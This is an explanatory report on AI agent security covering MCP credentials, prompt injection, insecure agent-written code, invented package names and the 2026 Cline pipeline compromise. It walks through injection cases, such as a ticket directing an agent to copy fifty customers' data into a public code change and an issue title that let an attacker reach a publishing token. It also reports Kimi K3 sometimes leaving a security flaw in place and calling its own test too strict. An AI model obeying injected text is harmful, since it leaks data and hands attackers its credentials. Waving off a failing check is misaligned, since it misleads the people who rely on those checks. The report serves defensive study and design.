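# Securing AI systems across code, agent identities, private connections and software supply chains

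## How an AI agent is connected to an organisation's systems

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program sends the model some text, and the model returns either an answer or the name and inputs of a tool to use next. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. A tool can do almost anything that software can do, such as search a folder, query a database or install a package. Organisations now let agents write code, hold passwords and keys, and reach systems that used to be inaccessible from the internet. Securing such an agent draws on the older fields of safe coding, identity management, network defence and control over software suppliers.

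In this invented example, a company sells invoicing software. Its customers report problems through a public web form, and each report becomes a ticket. An AI support agent reads the tickets and queries an internal database of customer accounts. When the software is at fault, the agent opens a code change, which is a proposed edit that a developer reviews before it is added to the product. The company keeps the source code of its invoicing plug-in in a public repository, so anyone can read the code and any proposed edits.

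The agent reaches all three systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to call tools and read data. The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port, which replaces a different cable for every device with one standard connector. In July 2026, the project's maintainers reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

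The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the application that the user works in. The host runs the conversation with the model and creates a separate client for each MCP server it connects to. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools, and it can run on the same machine as the host or on a remote one. The support agent's host is the company's support application, which has three clients, one each for the ticket, database and repository servers.

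### One request from start to finish

A support employee types a request to look into ticket 4127, find out why the customer's March invoice shows the wrong tax, and fix the software if it is at fault. The browser sends the request to the host with a session token, a string that the company's sign-in system issued when the employee logged in.

The host then sends the model a single block of text containing the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of the available tools. Each server supplies its own part of the list, giving each tool's name, a plain-language description and the form of its inputs. The model usually runs on the seller's computers. The host authenticates with an API key, a long secret string that identifies the company as the seller's customer but does not identify the employee.

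The model's reply is structured text that names a tool, `get_ticket`, and an input, 4127. The model holds no credential and has no connection to the ticket system, so the call runs only if the host carries it out. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Because this is a recommendation ("should") and not a requirement ("must"), a host that runs routine calls without asking anyone can still conform.

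If the host allows the call, the client sends it to the ticket server with an access token, a string that lets whoever presents it use a service within stated limits. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how the client obtains the token, using OAuth, a standard by which a user grants an application limited access without sharing a password. The client first calls without a token. The server rejects the call and can list in its response the permissions, or scopes, that the call needs, such as `tickets:read`. The client then opens a browser window where the employee approves the request, and an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, returns a token issued only for that ticket server. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the ticket server must reject any token issued for a different recipient.

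MCP makes authorization optional. A server on the same machine as the host normally reads its credentials from the environment, the settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Any other program that can read those settings can read the credentials too.

The ticket server needs its own credential to fetch the ticket from the ticket system. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to pass on the token it received from the client, so that a token for one service cannot be used to access another. In the example, each server has a service account, which belongs to software rather than to a person. As a result, the database's log shows the same account name whichever employee asked the question.

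The ticket comes back along the same path without a new credential. The host adds it to the text and sends the whole text to the model again. The model then names `run_query` to look up the customer's tax settings. Once that result is in the text, the model names `open_change` and supplies a corrected line of code. After that, it writes an answer for the employee. One question has led to four requests to the model's provider and three tool calls.

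| Hop | What travels | Credential | Whom the credential identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to support application | The request | Session token | The employee |
| Support application to model provider | Instructions, tool list, everything fetched so far | API key | The company |
| Model back to support application | Name of a tool and its inputs | None | Nobody |
| MCP client to MCP server | The tool call | Access token for that server, with scopes | The application, acting for the employee |
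| MCP server to ticket system, database or repository | The query or the edit | The server's own account or token | The server |
| Internal system back to the model | The result | None beyond those above | Nobody new |

### Where an attacker can push

The attack surface of a system is the set of all points where an attacker can try to enter or influence it. For the support agent, this includes the sign-in page, the three servers, every place that stores a token or key, and the public web form. Before the agent was added, a person read each ticket submitted through the form, and the worst a ticket could do was mislead that person. Now the ticket's text goes into a process that can query the customer database.

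A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The ticket crosses one when the host adds its text to the conversation. Under MCP's design, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and the host enforces this. But the host sends the model results from all three servers in the same text, so words in a ticket can influence a call to the database server even though the ticket server never contacts it.

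An attacker can exploit this gap through prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it, so that the system treats it as an instruction. For example, ticket 4128 might complain about an invoice and end with a paragraph telling the assistant to look up fifty other customers and paste their details into a test file in a code change. The background discussion in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that language models do not inherently separate trusted instructions from hostile content inside data. Methods that label outside text as data have so far been only partial defences. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which the user types, from indirect injection, which arrives in material the agent fetches, such as tickets. A chatbot that follows such a paragraph writes something odd, whereas an agent with tools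 may go on to alter files, call other services and update databases, a difference that *Agentao* (2026) also stresses.

Security engineers had a name for the resulting failure long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to write debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

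According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The support agent likewise acts on both the employee's approval and the servers' own accounts, while some of its instructions come from a stranger's text. Its position is worse because those instructions can appear anywhere in a ticket, in ordinary prose, whereas the compiler accepted outside requests only in the file name, where a programmer could have checked them.

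Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use, so whoever asks for the output must also supply the permission to write it. Here, each ticket would arrive with permission for only that customer's rows. Whatever instructions ticket 4128 contained, the agent's query for fifty other customers would then fail. Somebody must limit the permission to what the ticket needs beforehand, which is easy for a lookup and harder for a task like "find out what went wrong".

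### Least privilege and zero trust

Under the principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the permissions that its current task needs. MCP supports this in places. Clients should request only the scopes that an operation needs, and a server may omit from its tool list any tool that the caller's scopes do not permit, so an employee without the right to edit code might never see `open_change`. But when a token lacks the scopes for an operation, the client should request a new one that combines the old scopes with the additional ones, to avoid losing permissions it needs for other work. An agent that starts the day with permission to read tickets can therefore have much broader permissions by the afternoon.

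According to the comparison of defences in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), scoped credentials limit the damage that a compromised agent can do but do not prevent injected instructions from steering it. The support agent must be able to open code changes to do its job, so even with well-scoped permissions, an attacker can always try to make it open one through injected text.

Zero trust applies least privilege to every request. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. In older networks, a firewall guarded the edge, and anyone who got through could reach a broad collection of systems inside. Rose and colleagues assume that an attacker is already inside, and that a company's own network deserves no more trust than any other.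 A policy decision point decides on access and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision, as close to the resource as possible.

Three of their seven tenets bear most directly on the support agent. The company does not trust a request just because of its network location, so a call to the database server from inside the company's building gets the same scrutiny as one from a café. The company grants access for one session at a time, with only the privileges the task needs, and passing the check at the ticket server does not give the agent access to the database server. The decision to grant access also depends on circumstances such as the state of the machine, the time of the request and the requester's past behaviour.

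"Zero Trust Architecture" uses an airport boarding area as an example of an implicit trust zone, where staff treat everyone past the security checkpoint as trusted. It recommends making such zones as small as possible. The conversation inside the host is also an implicit trust zone, and a problematic one because the checks at the ticket server cover the token and the caller but not the text of the ticket, which then sits next to the employee's request.

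Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this in a short passage on software agents that manage security systems. They describe an attacker tricking such an agent into performing a task that the attacker has no right to perform. They also note that software often faces weaker authentication requirements than people do, such as an API key where a person would need a second proof of identity. The passage leaves open how such agents should authenticate themselves.

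### What endpoint software and firewalls record

Most companies already run two kinds of defence that should detect an intruder. Endpoint software runs on each laptop and server and records which processes start, what started them, which files they open or change, and which addresses they contact. It raises an alarm when the pattern resembles an attack, such as a word processor launching a command shell or an unfamiliar program encrypting a thousand documents in a minute. A firewall sits between networks and allows or blocks connections, mainly by source, destination and port number. Some firewalls also inspect the contents of the traffic.

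Endpoint and network defences record the same activity for the legitimate ticket 4127 and the hostile ticket 4128. In each case the endpoint software records that the support application, a known program, opened connections to the model provider and to three approved MCP servers. No new process started and no strange file appeared. The firewall records encrypted connections to permitted addresses on the usual port. The database server finds that the token is valid, was issued for that server and carries the right scope. The database finds that the password is correct and that the account may read the table being queried. All these records are accurate, but they don't include the reason for the query, which is where the two runs differ. That reason appears only in the ticket and the employee's request, and none of these defences compares them with the call.

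Malware can usually be detected because it has to do things that the machine's normal programs do not, such as install itself, steal a password or probe neighbouring computers. The person who wrote ticket 4128 needs to do none of this, because the agent already has the program, the password and the route. The developer's review doesn't prevent the leak either, because the repository is public and the fifty customers' details are visible as soon as the agent opens the change.

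Decrypting the agent's traffic would be of limited help in detecting data theft, because the agent normally sends every row it fetches to the model provider. A data-loss tool, which searches outgoing traffic for sensitive records, would therefore find customer data leaving the company even when nothing is wrong. *Attestation is All You Need*, which is about agents on scientific supercomputers, focuses on the same risk, that a hijacked agent with valid credentials smuggles data out through its encrypted traffic to the model. Monitoring tools struggle to interpret this traffic. If the agent runs on a vendor's computers, the company's endpoint software is not present there.

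Network tools still have some use. Companies can study the metadata of encrypted traffic, such as addresses, as Rose and colleagues point out, and a system that tracks past behaviour can deny requests from a compromised account when its behaviour changes. That works well for an account whose activity varies little, but a support agent runs different queries for every ticket, so fifty extra rows may not stand out. The July 2026 version of MCP also moved the tool name into a header, a labelled line at the top of each web request, so that a gateway placed where the encryption ends can allow or block calls by tool name. Here the header would read `run_query` for both tickets. Server developers can also copy individual inputs into headers, but the protocol's own example copies the region where a database query should run and leaves the query text in the body.

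An identity check still decides which tables ticket 4128 can reach, but it cannot tell a good request from a bad one within that range. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that identity-based defences become ineffective once the agent itself carries out the malicious operation with legitimate credentials. The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, keeps authentication, authorisation and input validation as necessary measures, but adds that agents bring risks which established defences do not adequately address. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the MCP specification states that consent and tool safety cannot be enforced at the protocol level, which leaves those choices to whoever builds the hosts, clients and servers.

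### Four areas on the example

The agent reads and writes code at the repository end of the path. The corrected tax line may contain a new security flaw, which will ship to every customer if the reviewer misses it. Reading from the repository is also risky, because comments, bug reports and project files can carry injected instructions just as a ticket can.

The agent's identity consists of all the credentials in the table: the API key, the access tokens and the service accounts behind the servers. An attacker who steals one of these does not need to inject anything. According to the MCP specification, requests made with a stolen token "appear legitimate" to the service receiving them. The specification recommends short-lived tokens so that a stolen one stops working sooner.

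The private connection runs between the MCP client and the database, which the company keeps off the internet. If the support application runs in the company's own building, this connection stays on the internal network. If a vendor hosts the agent, the company needs a way to let the vendor's requests in. One option is a tunnel, a connection opened from inside the private network through which an outside service can send requests back. Firewalls tend to be less strict about tunnels than about incoming connections because a tunnel starts as an outgoing connection.

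The agent's security also depends on the model, software and tools the company used to build it. The support application contains packages written by outside developers, the three MCP servers may have been downloaded, and the company's developers add extensions to their editors. Companies can ask for a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file, but many components come without one. A malicious package in the host runs as part of the support application, so it can typically read the API key and access tokens from the application's memory without first manipulating the model.

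## Security flaws in code written by AI agents

When the support agent proposes its corrected tax line, the reviewing developer can quickly check that the March invoice now shows the right amount. It takes longer to check that the new code doesn't also let one customer open another customer's invoices, because that risk isn't in the ticket and the software runs normally with or without the flaw. Researchers who study agent-written code therefore score it on both functional tests, which check that it does what the user asked, and security tests, which try to exploit it.

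### Working code and secure code

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, SusVibes, from security flaws that human programmers had introduced into open-source Python projects and that were later fixed. (Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and accepting what the agent writes with little review.) For each task, they took the version of a project just before a fix, then used an agent to remove the flawed feature and write a request describing only what the feature should do. The agent under test had to write the feature again, inside a project that averaged 236,000 lines of code.

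Zhao and colleagues ran the 186 tasks on twelve combinations of agent software and model. Claude Sonnet 4, running in the open-source program SWE-agent, solved the most, with working code on 57% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure on 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security hole. No combination produced working, secure code on more than 12.9% of the tasks. In one task, the agent rewrote the password check of Django, a popular framework for building websites. The safe version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately for these accounts, so an attacker could work out from the response times which usernames exist. It passed the functional tests because it still gave the right answer.

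Models have improved a lot since then. Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, runs an extended, 200-task edition of SusVibes. In its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent scored 55.3% for working code and 7.8% for code that was also secure. In September 2026, Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* reported scores of 87.2% and 37.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A few days later, Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* reported 82.1% and 34.1% for OpenAI's newest model.

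A larger share of working code is now secure, but users who accept any code that works still get about as many insecure features per request. Of the solutions that worked, 43% were secure for Fable 5.1, compared with 14% for Sonnet 4. Fable 5.1 also completes many more tasks, so out of 100 requests it returned about 50 features that worked but had a security flaw, compared with about 48 for Sonnet 4.

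The fixes in these tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs doesn't count a solution when it finds that the agent recalled or looked up the known fix. Excluding these solutions lowers some models' scores considerably, with Claude Opus 5 dropping from 46.4% to 32.4% on the combined measure. Endor Labs also reported in *Recall, not reasoning* that some of its earlier scores were too high because its checks had missed such cases. The lower figures are a better guide for a company because its private code has no published fix for a model to remember.

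*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, in which the agent writes a few functions, whole files or a larger part of the project. The instructions never mention security. Across six models, 73.6% to 91.3% of the solutions worked, while only 16.4% to 25.1% were also secure. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score, but it wrote secure code in all three tasks for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities, so a model that avoids a flaw in one task may well introduce it in another.

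These scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. SusVibes contains only features that a human programmer got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured hard cases, so neither benchmark measures how much everyday agent-written code is insecure. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a different set of 48 tasks and produced working, secure code in 86.7% of runs. Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 came out within weeks of each other, so the choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between 86.7% and Fable 5.1's 37.4%.

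### What a reminder changes

Wu and colleagues also reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its share of working solutions fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained about 16 points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 1.1.

Other experiments found a smaller benefit from security prompts and a larger drop in working code. Zhao and colleagues had included a mild reminder from the start. When they told the agent which category of weakness a task involved, the combined score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they asked the agent to work out the likely weaknesses first, the share of working solutions dropped by seven percentage points. Sonnet 5.5 also wrote less working code when the prompt asked for security, although nearly all the code that worked was then secure.

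| Measured by | Model | Security reminder | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Works but is insecure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 57.0 | 11.8 | 45.2 |
| Endor Labs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 55.3 | 7.8 | 47.5 |
| Compagna | Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 87.2 | 37.4 | 49.8 |
| Compagna | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 82.1 | 34.1 | 48.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 89.1 | 24.7 | 64.4 |
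| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 87.6 | 46.2 | 41.4 |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 94.2 | 86.7 | 7.5 |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 88.8 | 87.9 | 0.9 |

### Which flaws agents write

Agents do fairly well on standard security choices. Amplifying, which benchmarks the decisions coding agents make when nobody specifies them, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each met about 84% of its basic security requirements. It ran only twelve sessions, so this is weak evidence, but Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. The six models they tested did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, where 34.3% of attempts produced secure code. A check next to the vulnerable line prevents a memory error, and careful programmers add it without being asked.

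The models did worst when secure code depended on a rule that the request didn't mention. They wrote secure code only 0.7% of the time when the danger was revealing data to the wrong person, and 2.4% of the time when it was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chose. For example, if the invoicing company asks for a feature that loads a customer's logo from a web address, the agent has to realise that a customer could enter the address of the company's internal database. The models' scores on both kinds of flaw stayed among the lowest even with the reminder.

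An agent can test its code thoroughly and still miss a security flaw. In one task, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, rebuilt a service that imports archives of YAML files, a text format often used for settings. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 functional tests, but failed all four security tests. It had used the standard YAML loader, which creates whatever kind of object an uploaded file names, and attackers can use this to run code on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe loader and passed.

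### Invented package names

Most programs rely on packages, which are software that other people have published. Developers install them by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, collect the names it invents and publish a malicious package under one of them. Any developer or agent that then follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Attackers also publish malicious versions of real packages, but in those attacks the package name is correct.

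Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 named software packages that did not exist. They generated 576,000 code samples from two sets of programming questions, one from Stack Overflow and one written by a language model. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 package names in all.

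Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The rate for commercial models has therefore hardly changed in two years, and the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach customers of several AI companies. Churilov estimates that collecting names on this scale costs about $1,160 in model fees.

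Few of these names have been registered so far. When Churilov checked the registries in November 2026, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in the previous six months, at least one of them with malware. His list of the 104 shared names had been accidentally public for that whole period, with no visible effect on registrations. However, at least 23 package names that the models still recommend once hosted malware, which the registries have since removed.

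The 3.6% to 5.0% rate also leaves out dangerous names that squatters already held, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if nobody had registered it when the model produced it. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the invented names from small, locally run models already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A tool that only checks whether a package exists would let all of those through. Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up. Such an agent gets an error when it tries to install a package with an unregistered name and can then correct itself, but it gets no such error once an attacker has registered the name.

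### More changes and fewer human reviews

A developer who reads the support agent's change may catch a security hole or a strange package name, but that depends on how many changes developers have to read. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges into its products. This self-reported figure does not cover who checks the code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a business software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month, by which time it had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

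The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people who reviewed them grew to only 1.5 times. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

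The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The flat rate is much weaker evidence about security, because developers reverse a change when something breaks, and a missing permission check breaks nothing until somebody exploits it. He and colleagues also caution that they studied one company, which was keen on AI and gave its engineers unlimited tool budgets.

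Evidence from public repositories is mixed on whether people review AI-assisted code less often. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the difference vanished after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI were closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

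Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team merges 100 changes a month, 5 of them contain a security flaw, and reviewers catch 60% of the flaws. Then 2 flaws reach customers. If the team merges 200 changes with the same flaw rate, there are 10 flaws, and 4 reach customers. If reviewers are hurried and catch only 40%, 6 do. To get back to 2 without better review, the agents would have to write about a third as many flaws per change.

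### AI as a reviewer

AI can also review code as fast as it writes it. In the illustration, an AI reviewer that caught half of the 6 flaws that people missed would leave 3. If it replaced the human reviewers and caught half of all 10 flaws, 5 would get through. If it worked alongside people but missed the same flaws they did, all 6 would still get through. The value of an AI reviewer therefore depends on how many flaws it catches, how often it misses the same ones as people, and whether people keep reviewing.

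Results from 2026 only partly show how well AI tools find security flaws in code. He et al. recorded how many pull requests AI tools reviewed but not how many flaws the tools caught. On *Cyber Model Arena*, the security company Wiz's tests of AI agents, the top-ranked agent succeeded on 49.4% of the tasks about vulnerabilities in code. That agent ran Claude Opus 4.6, which several models have since overtaken. A reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, gives a second-hand account of a single project, the widely used download tool cURL. According to the comment, cURL's original author, Daniel Stenberg, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model found one new vulnerability in cURL's library and raised three false alarms.

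Wu and colleagues suggest having a second model review the first model's code, because different models avoid different flaws. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of their six models wrote secure code, while the best single model did so for 25.1%. But someone has to identify the secure version, and no model wrote one for the other 56%. Spotting a flaw may be easier than avoiding it, but the benchmark did not test that. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes in Endor Labs' tests for about $10 each, but that the same run left about $7,800 of human review, because nobody could tell which fixes were secure without reading all of them. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning applies to any set of changes that mixes good and bad ones.

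An AI reviewer is also vulnerable to prompt injection through the code it reads. AI review is worth adding because it is cheap and catches some flaws, but the evidence doesn't yet support replacing human reviewers with it for code where a flaw would be serious.

### Controls

The invoicing company can add security tests to its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes its software. The pipeline can run these tests on every proposed change, however many the agents write, and block any change that fails one. For example, a test might log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and fail if the software returns it.

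Wu and colleagues found that many existing tests for the vulnerabilities they studied only searched the source code for particular text, so a solution could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program and accepted a test only if it failed on the flawed version and passed on the repaired one. A company can apply the same rule whenever it fixes a flaw. The agent that writes the code should not be able to edit or overrule the tests, because when Kimi K3's own tests exposed a security problem, it sometimes left the problem in place and concluded that the test was too strict.

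The company can also scan code before each commit, the step that records a change in the project's history. The plug-in's repository is public, so anyone can copy a password or API key as soon as it appears there, and a scan afterwards is too late. A scanner can flag risky calls, such as the standard YAML loader, and any package the project hasn't used before. Many bad names do exist on the registry, so a safer rule allows only packages on an approved list and has a person review each new name. Scanners look for patterns, so they usually fail to detect a missing permission check. Developers can often skip a scan on their own machines, so the pipeline should repeat it.

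The remaining control is to have people closely review changes to sensitive paths, the files and folders where a flaw would do most damage. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that human review is most needed for code that decides who may see which data and code that contacts other servers. For the invoicing company, sensitive paths include the sign-in system, customer records and the pipeline's own settings, since an agent that can change those settings can switch off the security tests. If a fifth of the 200 changes in the illustration touch such paths, reviewers have 40 to read closely instead of 200 to skim. A list of folders won't catch everything, since the logo feature could easily sit among the page layout files.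 Also requiring a person's approval for any change that opens a new network connection would cover part of that gap.

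## Coding agents that act on untrusted text: the Cline compromise of 2026

An agent that works inside the build pipeline can do damage without writing any code for release, and so without having to get past the reviewers and tests that stand between insecure code and customers. Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs, added such an agent to its pipeline in December 2025. Less than two months later, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

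### From a public post to a publishing token

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Anyone with a free account can open an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a change. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job that used Claude to sort and answer new issues. GitHub Actions, the site's build service, started the job whenever someone opened an issue. The job inserted the issue's title into Claude's instructions, so strangers could write part of them. Claude could also read the project, browse the web and run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

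The agent's formal permissions were limited. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the agent could read the repository, which was already public, and write to issues, but it could not change the code. Its commands ran on a temporary machine.

A cache linked the triage agent to the release system. Pipeline jobs use it to store files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Every job on the project's main branch could read and write this cache, even if the job wasn't configured to use one. The job that published Cline's nightly test version loaded third-party packages from the cache and held the tokens for publishing Cline on npm and two marketplaces for editor extensions. An attacker who controlled the triage agent's shell could plant altered packages in the cache and wait for the nightly job to run them with access to the tokens.

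The nightly release tokens gave the same publishing access as the production tokens, because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. According to the timeline in his *Clinejection*, he followed up three times by email or direct message and got no substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. Staff had checked an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which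 replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. The program was identical to the previous release, but the package contained a new install script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline published a corrected release at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30 a.m., according to the public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that npm recorded about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. The number of affected machines may be lower, because build systems often download the same package repeatedly. The compromise did not affect Cline's editor extensions, which account for most of its users.

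The advisory rates the severity as low. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells monitoring for build pipelines, considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent because it can run permanently in the background with access to the whole disk. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. Plate is probably right that the harm was low, but only because the attacker chose a mild payload. An install script can run any command that the person installing the package could run.

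The evidence that the attacker got the token through the triage agent is strong but circumstantial. Cline's account describes the route an attacker could have taken but includes no record of the theft. Khan noticed odd failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces of a known cache-tampering tool, but he could not tell how the intruder had got in. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used public archives of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained an injection aimed at the triage agent. The issue's author had apparently copied Khan's experiments from a test repository Khan had left public. Bargury found that the same GitHub account had probed another company's test repository the day before, and concluded that the account probably belonged to a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw.

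That issue appeared 27 days after Khan's private report. The repair took half an hour once Cline's staff started it, so reading the report in January would probably have prevented the incident.

### Where the chain could have been cut

Khan advised Cline to limit the agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. Without a shell, the agent could still have posted a silly reply, but it could not have written to the cache. The release jobs could also have stopped using the cache, which would have added a few minutes to each build. Cline's production release job already worked without it, and the nightly job does now. Khan's third suggestion was to publish nightly versions under a separate publisher and package name, so that nobody could use a stolen nightly token to publish to the package most people install.

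Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but the approval was a step in the pipeline, so anyone with the token could bypass it by publishing to npm directly. Cline had published earlier versions through npm's trusted publishing, which gives the pipeline a short-lived credential for each release, but npm still accepted the old token. Plate recommends turning off publishing by token once trusted publishing works. Cline has since done this, and when it replaces a credential, it now tests that the old one no longer works.

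Outsiders have attacked build pipelines for years, but they usually had to contribute code or take over a maintainer's account. Opening an issue is much easier. Another security company, Aikido, had already described the same misconfiguration under the name PromptPwnd, so the weakness was not unique to Cline. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in a pipeline that processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

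The invoicing company's plug-in repository is also public, so the company should list every pipeline job that a stranger can trigger and check what each one shares with the jobs that hold publishing credentials. Reviewing the agent's permissions would not reveal the problem, since Cline's triage agent had no permission to publish.

### Why filters and training are not enough

A company that leaves the agent's tools unchanged can filter out injected text or train the model to ignore it. Both help, but neither is reliable enough to be the only protection. Cline's agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, which followed the planted instruction every time Khan tried it in his test copy of the project.

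Anthropic's own tests of the same model gave more favourable results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's results for attacks on coding agents in which the attacker adapted after each failure. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets clearly withstand more attempts than that rate implies. Even so, an attacker on GitHub can easily open a hundred issues.

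Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the query before adding the visitor's text, so that the database can never treat the text as a command. The fix works because SQL, the language of database queries, has a strict grammar. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and models are trained to follow instructions wherever they appear, so a program cannot reliably separate an instruction from a description of one.

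*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, but those evaluations used fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed a text, checked the system's response and tried again. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

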